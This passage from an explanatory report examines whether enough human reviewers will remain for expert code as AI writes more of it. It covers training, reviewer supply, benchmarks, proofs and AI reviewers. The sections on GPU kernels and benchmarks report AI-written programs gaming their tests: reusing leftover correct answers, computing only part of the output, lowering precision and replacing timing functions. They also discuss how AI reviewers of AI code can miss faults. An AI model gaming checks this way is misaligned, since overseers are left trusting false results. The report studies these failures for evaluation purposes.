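Burns and colleagues also recommend that universities spend less time on programming exercises and more on requirements, specifications and system design. That would prepare students to direct AI agents. But if people learn to debug mainly by making and fixing their own mistakes, the change would also remove some of the practice reviewers need. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that students who no longer learn through programming will need entirely new teaching methods, which nobody has yet shown to work.

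*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) used contest records to track 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in how they practised. It reports that users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had been on teams for the IOI or the ICPC, the leading supervised contests. Among newer contestants who reached the ICPC, those whose practice had shifted furthest towards AI tended to do better in contests held without AI.

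One explanation is that some people use AI to learn and others use it to avoid learning, and that supervised contests select the first group. But the study was observational, and the same pattern would appear if contestants who were already struggling turned to AI for help.

### AI as a tutor

AI can also help people learn if it makes them do the thinking. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with a carefully designed AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in a class with active teaching. The tutor had them complete the reasoning steps themselves. In a longer, two-year trial, a tutor that coached students instead of giving answers produced only small gains, no larger than those from ordinary practice software.

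Students may also ask for help too soon. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people used AI more when asking cost less, and those who asked for it did worse once it was gone. But they may have asked because they found the puzzles harder, and solving a puzzle is quite different from learning a large code base.

None of these trials tested using AI to explain an unfamiliar project, which could be the use that matters most for expert code. A newcomer to the sensor driver could ask why the registry keeps records that it has refused, and get an answer in seconds instead of waiting days for a busy maintainer. This could save a lot of time over several years. But someone who asks the AI only to fix the driver may never learn that the rule exists.

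### The next decade and after

For the next several years, the number of reviewers depends mainly on people who are already developers. Suppose 60,000 people can review expert code, and each took ten years to qualify and then reviews for 25 years. If the total is steady, 2,400 people qualify and 2,400 stop each year. The table shows what would happen if the number of new developers had fallen permanently at the start of 2023.

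| Start of year | Reviewers if 20% fewer start | Reviewers if 50% fewer start |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 2038 | 57,600 | 54,000 |
| 2043 | 55,200 | 48,000 |
| 2058 | 48,000 | 30,000 |

Even the larger fall has no effect for ten years, and the total takes another 25 years to halve.

The total has probably not been steady. JetBrains' count of professional developers rose by almost half from 2019 to 2025, so many people will reach ten years' experience over the next decade. Everyone who will have that much experience by the start of 2033 is already in the profession. If enough of them stay and work on expert code, the number of reviewers will grow until then, even if companies hire very few new developers.

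More qualified people won't necessarily mean more time for review. Chen and Stratton found that gains in coding productivity from AI don't fully translate into software output or employment, because code review has become a bottleneck for agents' work. Companies may respond by competing for the same experienced people. The IEEE Computer Society's *Code Faster Today … Fail Faster Tomorrow?* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Forrester that hiring a senior developer will take twice as long. The society uses this forecast to promote its own certificate for engineers.

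The shortage of time could also slow training. Kernel newcomers learn partly from maintainers' comments on their changes, and an overwhelmed maintainer has less time to explain why a change is wrong.

In the longer run, the supply depends on how many people start out and how many of them learn to review. If both the number who start and the share who become reviewers fall by a fifth, 36% fewer will qualify each year. Current data are poor at detecting a fall in that share. Records of AI use are much better at showing how people apply the skills they have than whether they are gaining new ones, which *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the stock–formation gap. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

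A shortage of capable reviewers would be slow to fix. If companies noticed in 2035 that they had too few and hired more beginners, most of those beginners wouldn't be ready to review expert code until the 2040s, unless AI tutors had made training much faster.

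## Can tests, proofs or AI reviewers take the expert's place?

Tests, proofs and AI reviewers can each do part of an expert's work, and they catch many faults that people miss. All three still need someone who knows what the code should do, though that person can sometimes do the work once and have a computer repeat it.

Companies are turning to these methods because they are short of time for review. LeadDev, which publishes articles for software managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe in 2026. Kerner (2026) reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

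CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports, from another survey, that the bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. A company that helps developers find the causes of bugs commissioned that survey. Each sponsor sells a remedy for the problem its survey found, so neither ranking of bottlenecks deserves much weight. But the shortage is probably real, because Chen and Stratton found longer reviews in the records of firms that adopted agents.

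In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code. These reviews are often shallow, as 58% said they understand what a change is meant to do but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. Only 22% said their organisations track how many defects reach users, so most organisations would find it hard to tell whether a new way of reviewing let more defects through.

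### Passing the tests and getting accepted

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a change to fix each problem, and the fix counts if it passes automatic tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, checked how well those tests substitute for a maintainer's review. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

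The maintainers would have accepted only about a third to a half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of this gap arises because maintainers disagree with each other. When METR gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted years ago, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides a model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

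The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the code broke something else or didn't fix the original problem, faults that tests are supposed to catch.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of doing better. They had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the result is better evidence about tests than about current AI. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a real change can also be too strict, because they were written to check one particular solution. This was rare in METR's sample. When maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid change for only one of 27 problems.

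Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin, has tried to write down maintainers' judgement in advance. For the first version of its benchmark, more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They listed every requirement a change must meet for them to accept it, and a solution that fails any of these scores zero. Tests cover the requirements that can be checked by running the code, and an AI model judges the rest.

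In one task, a single function has to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would give the same result. But if someone later changes the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line of the long warning will be saved.

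Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and puts more emphasis on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that a careful developer would infer. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in a similar function. The kernel developers found such a case, in which "almost everyone" had mishandled a sister function.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
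|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

These scores are from the launch in October 2026. A change that a maintainer would accept can still lose points for style, so the scores aren't the share of changes that are acceptable. If acceptable changes averaged 80% of the points, a score of 45.5% would mean that about 57% of changes were acceptable.

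The benchmark shows that a computer can apply an expert's judgement once experts have written it down as a list of requirements. The first version had 150 tasks, so at 40 hours each the maintainers spent at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. Cognition can reuse that work to test every new model. But a new change to a real project has no such list, and writing one would take far longer than reviewing the change.

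Code that maintainers have accepted can also be an unreliable model answer. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted. Cognition says its checks often found subtle cases that the original code handled wrongly, though not every difference reflects a fault in that code. In one project, an AI agent found a security flaw, which Cognition reported to the maintainers after a person confirmed it.

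### The GPU programs that skipped the work

A bad test can do more harm than no test if an AI system is searching for any program that passes. In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels, which are programs for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. Few people have the expertise to write fast kernels.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used language models to write new versions of standard calculations. The system timed each version and checked its output against the standard program's. The fastest versions that passed became examples for the next round. The paper reported that the system matched or beat the standard program on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speed on those tasks was 1.52 times the standard, and on a few it was more than 50 times. Sakana advertised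 speed gains of 10 to 100 times.

Many of the gains were false. Sakana blamed "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" without giving details, but *Kevin* (2025), a paper that used the same set of tasks, describes a flaw that fits. The evaluation code ran the standard program first, which left the correct answers in a block of memory. The new program then received the same block for its own answers. If it calculated only some of them, or none, the rest were already there from the standard program's run. The new program passed the comparison and looked extremely fast because it had done almost no work. *Kevin* fixed this by running the new program first.

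People outside the company noticed the problem after Sakana published more than 17,000 of the programs as verified, which let others run them. Two days after the paper, Sakana apologised in a statement, copied in *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), and thanked readers such as one who posts as main_horse for identifying the problem. Sakana had caught the system reusing earlier results once before and thrown those results out, according to Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, but that didn't stop it from happening again.

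Later tests found that AI could speed up this kind of code, but by far less than 100 times. *EvoEngineer* (2025) retested the published programs on the simplest group of tasks. The median speed fell from 1.13 times the standard speed to 0.82 times, and the number of successes fell from 63 to 22. A fresh run of the same method with the flaw fixed reached 1.10 times. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from the same month as Sakana's announcement, measured an average speedup of about 1.8 times with a different system.

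An impossibly fast result is a sign that something is wrong, and spotting one doesn't require reading the code. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, gives an example. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations, and a common Nvidia chip can do at most 990 trillion a second. The job must therefore take at least 0.14 milliseconds. If a program seems to finish sooner, either it isn't doing the full calculation or its time was measured incorrectly. An expert has to work out the limit once for each kind of calculation, and a computer can then apply it to every program.

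This check catches only absurd claims. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two programs that were supposed to turn each row of 393,216 numbers into shares adding up to 1. The average share is about 0.0000025, and the test ignored errors thousands of times larger than that, so a table of zeros would pass. The programs filled in as little as 0.3% of the table. A tool built to detect cheating missed both. The researchers investigated only because one program appeared to be 283 times faster than the standard, and they might not have looked if it had appeared to be 1.5 times faster.

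Such cases are common when AI agents optimise for speed. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions (14.5% of the total) for gaming the measurement. The most common trick was calculating with less precise numbers than the task required, and some programs replaced the function that timed them. The Stanford lab found that new tricks appear whenever it blocks the known ones, and it still advises people to inspect high-scoring programs by hand.

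*Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a gap between what a program is supposed to do and what anyone has tested. For example, a program may be supposed to multiply tables of any size but work only for the sizes in the test. More tests narrow the gap but can't cover every size.

### What a proof can settle

A machine-checked proof can cover every size at once. It shows through a series of logical steps that the program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects the proof if one doesn't follow. People still have to trust the checker and judge whether the specification is right, but they don't have to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

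Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. An omission like this is easy to spot in a one-line specification, but much harder to spot in one that describes an operating system.

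The sensor driver shows how a plausible specification can make matters worse. Suppose the specification requires a driver to free all the memory it requested if its start-up fails. The original driver is correct but breaks this rule, while the version with the dangerous extra line follows it. To rule out the fault, the specification must state that the registry keeps the records it refuses and frees them itself. Whoever writes it therefore needs the same knowledge as a qualified reviewer, but only once. After that, the checker would reject the extra line in every driver, however tidy the change looked.

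Verified software has had faults of this kind. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler, proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it and several other compilers with randomly generated programs, and found faults in the CompCert stages that the proof didn't cover. CompCert also sometimes produced an instruction containing a number too large to fit in it, because the formal description of the processor left out the size limit. But in the stages that the proof did cover, they found none of the errors that turned up in every other compiler they tested.

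Proofs have remained rare because they take so much work. The 20 person-years spent on seL4, the verified kernel, work out to about 435 lines of code per person per year, with 23 lines of proof for each line of code. There seems to be no proper count of people trained to write such proofs, but Kleppmann guesses that a few hundred could do it at the level of seL4.

AI is changing how much human work proofs take, because models can now write many long proofs themselves. Proof-writing suits AI unusually well because the checker rejects wrong attempts, so they waste only computing time. For this reason, Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software development.

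How much expert time this saves depends on how much of the work was proof. If specifying seL4 had taken two of the 20 years and AI had written all of the proof, the human work would have fallen by 90%, and the same specialists could have covered ten times as much code. If the specification had taken ten years, the human work would have fallen by half. AI can draft specifications too, but somebody has to judge the draft, because if it contains the same misunderstanding as the program, the proof will be valid even though the program does the wrong thing.

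Many of the decisions maintainers make have no specification. A proof can't show that a change is worth having, or that other people can maintain it. The warning function in the FrontierCode task did exactly what its users needed, but a maintainer would still have refused it.

### How reliable are AI reviewers?

AI reviewers don't need a specification, so projects can use them on almost any change. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports. Models have since improved too much for those results to describe current reviewers, but false alarms are still a problem.

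In the 7.0 cycle, which ended in February 2026, the Linux kernel's networking developers had an AI system review every submission for the first time. Kicinski estimated from internal graphs that about 13% of its reviews were completely wrong or not worth reporting. It also caught many real faults, especially in error paths, where the sensor driver's fault was. The average set of changes went through 2.24 versions before the maintainers were finished with it, up from 1.96 in the previous cycle. Kicinski took this as a sign that the AI was catching more problems, though single changes needed slightly fewer versions than before.

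The main complaint was that the AI found different problems each time. Kicinski attributes this to the AI's ability to generate endless things to investigate, which it explores in a fairly random order. Repeating the review therefore helps, but also produces more false alarms. If 13% of reviews are wrong and the mistakes are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of five reviews of the same change is wrong.

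Repeating the review won't help with facts that the AI never looks up. Kicinski noted that the agents rarely consulted the kernel's documentation, or even the notes describing the functions a change used. The rule about failed registrations is in one of those notes. The developers were already working on this in February, so later versions may do better.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who posts as gregkh (2026), gave a much worse figure for a different task. In August he wrote that at least a third of the security issues AI tools report in kernel code are "flat out wrong or harmful". Both figures can be right, because a reviewer of a new change has limited code to consider and can question the person who just wrote it, while a search for security flaws covers old code that may be safe for reasons nobody wrote down. The networking developers had also spent months tuning their system.

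Both figures describe the AI's reports, but neither gives its detection rate, the share of faults it finds. That rate distinguishes a qualified reviewer from someone who only makes good comments, because a reviewer could avoid false alarms by reporting only obvious faults and missing the rest.

*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) offers some evidence of what AI reviewers miss. It used two models, Claude and GPT, to look for cheating in 453 fast GPU programs that had already passed a strengthened set of tests.

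| Verdict | Programs |
|---|---|
| Both models flagged it | 6 |
| Only Claude flagged it | 8 |
| Only GPT flagged it | 34 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

Four of the six programs that both models flagged were cheating. The eight that only Claude flagged contained incorrect algebra that happened to pass the tests, but they weren't cheating. Most of the 34 that only GPT flagged had arguable differences in how they handled unusual values. A project that acted only when both models agreed would have accepted all eight programs with bad algebra. If it had acted on any flag, somebody would have had to examine 48 programs, most of them for little benefit. The researchers don't report searching the other 405 for faults, so even here the detection rate is unknown.

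AI reviewers have done fairly well on small or easy sets of programs where researchers knew the right answers. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the Sakana paper, describes three AI reviewers built to catch different kinds of error in GPU programs. They were right 73% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each set had only 30 programs, so a score of 80% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at spotting clear cases of programs gaming their tests, and that adding hidden tests helped very little.

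Companies that sell AI review have far more data, but it measures how often developers accept suggestions rather than whether the suggestions are right. Kodus' *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) tracked 180,739 suggestions from its AI reviewer and found that developers implemented a third of them. The share rose from 25% to 48% in eight months. The suggestions may have improved, or developers may have become more willing to accept them. A developer in a hurry can also accept a bad suggestion or ignore a good one.

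There is less evidence on AI and people reviewing code together. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said that a person always or usually checks what the AI reviewer flags. These checks remove false alarms but don't catch the faults the AI misses, because they cover only what it flagged.

### Who checks the AI reviewer?

AI review could let scarce experts concentrate on the changes that need them. Suppose a project receives 160 changes a week, eight of which contain a serious fault. Its one expert has time to read 40 changes and finds 70% of the faults in them. If the expert picks the 40 at random, they will include two faulty changes on average, and the expert will catch 1.4 faults a week. If an AI reviewer picks the 40 instead and includes 80% of the faulty changes, the expert will catch about 4.5 faults a week.

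The other view is that somebody still has to know whether the AI is choosing the right changes for the expert to read. If the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, it might send the expert only 20% of the faulty changes. The expert would then catch about 1.1 faults a week, fewer than by picking changes at random. In this example, the expert reads 25% of all changes, so a random pick would include about 25% of the faulty ones. The AI helps only if it picks out more than that.

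Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst whom Kerner interviewed, thinks AI can help with review but wouldn't let the agent that wrote the code make the final judgment on it. Using a different model is an easy precaution, and the disagreements between Claude and GPT over the GPU programs suggest that they miss different things. But different models can still lack the same fact, as five AI reviews did with the financial convention described earlier. Human reviewers on one team can too, so this isn't a reason to rely on people alone.

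Some companies use risk to decide which changes need human review. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review. He recommended sending changes to areas such as payments and access rights to an engineer who owns that code. This saves a lot of expert time if somebody can tell which changes are risky, but 68% in the LeadDev survey said reviewers don't consistently know. The sensor driver fix would probably count as low-risk, since it adds only one line to a small driver.

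An AI reviewer's objections are easier to trust than its approvals, because it can support an objection with an input that makes the program fail, as a Codeforces hacker does. Kroah-Hartman demands similar evidence in a part of the kernel that holds unfinished drivers. He accepts AI-assisted changes there only if they are security fixes and the contributor has tested the problem on the hardware the driver controls and can prove that the change fixes it. An approval comes with no such evidence, so people have to judge it by the reviewer's record.

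Building up that record from ordinary work is slow. In the first version of the example, the AI clears 120 changes a week, and 1.6 of them are faulty. If the expert rereads six of the cleared changes each week, they will find a missed fault only about once every 18 weeks.

Planting known faults is much quicker. An expert could write 100 faulty changes, some breaking rules found only in another file, and mix them with real changes in a test copy of the project. The project would know the AI's detection rate within days. The maintainers who built FrontierCode similarly wrote deliberately bad solutions to see whether their own grading would accept them. Inventing good faults takes a qualified reviewer, but the project can reuse one person's set to test every AI reviewer it considers, including new models.
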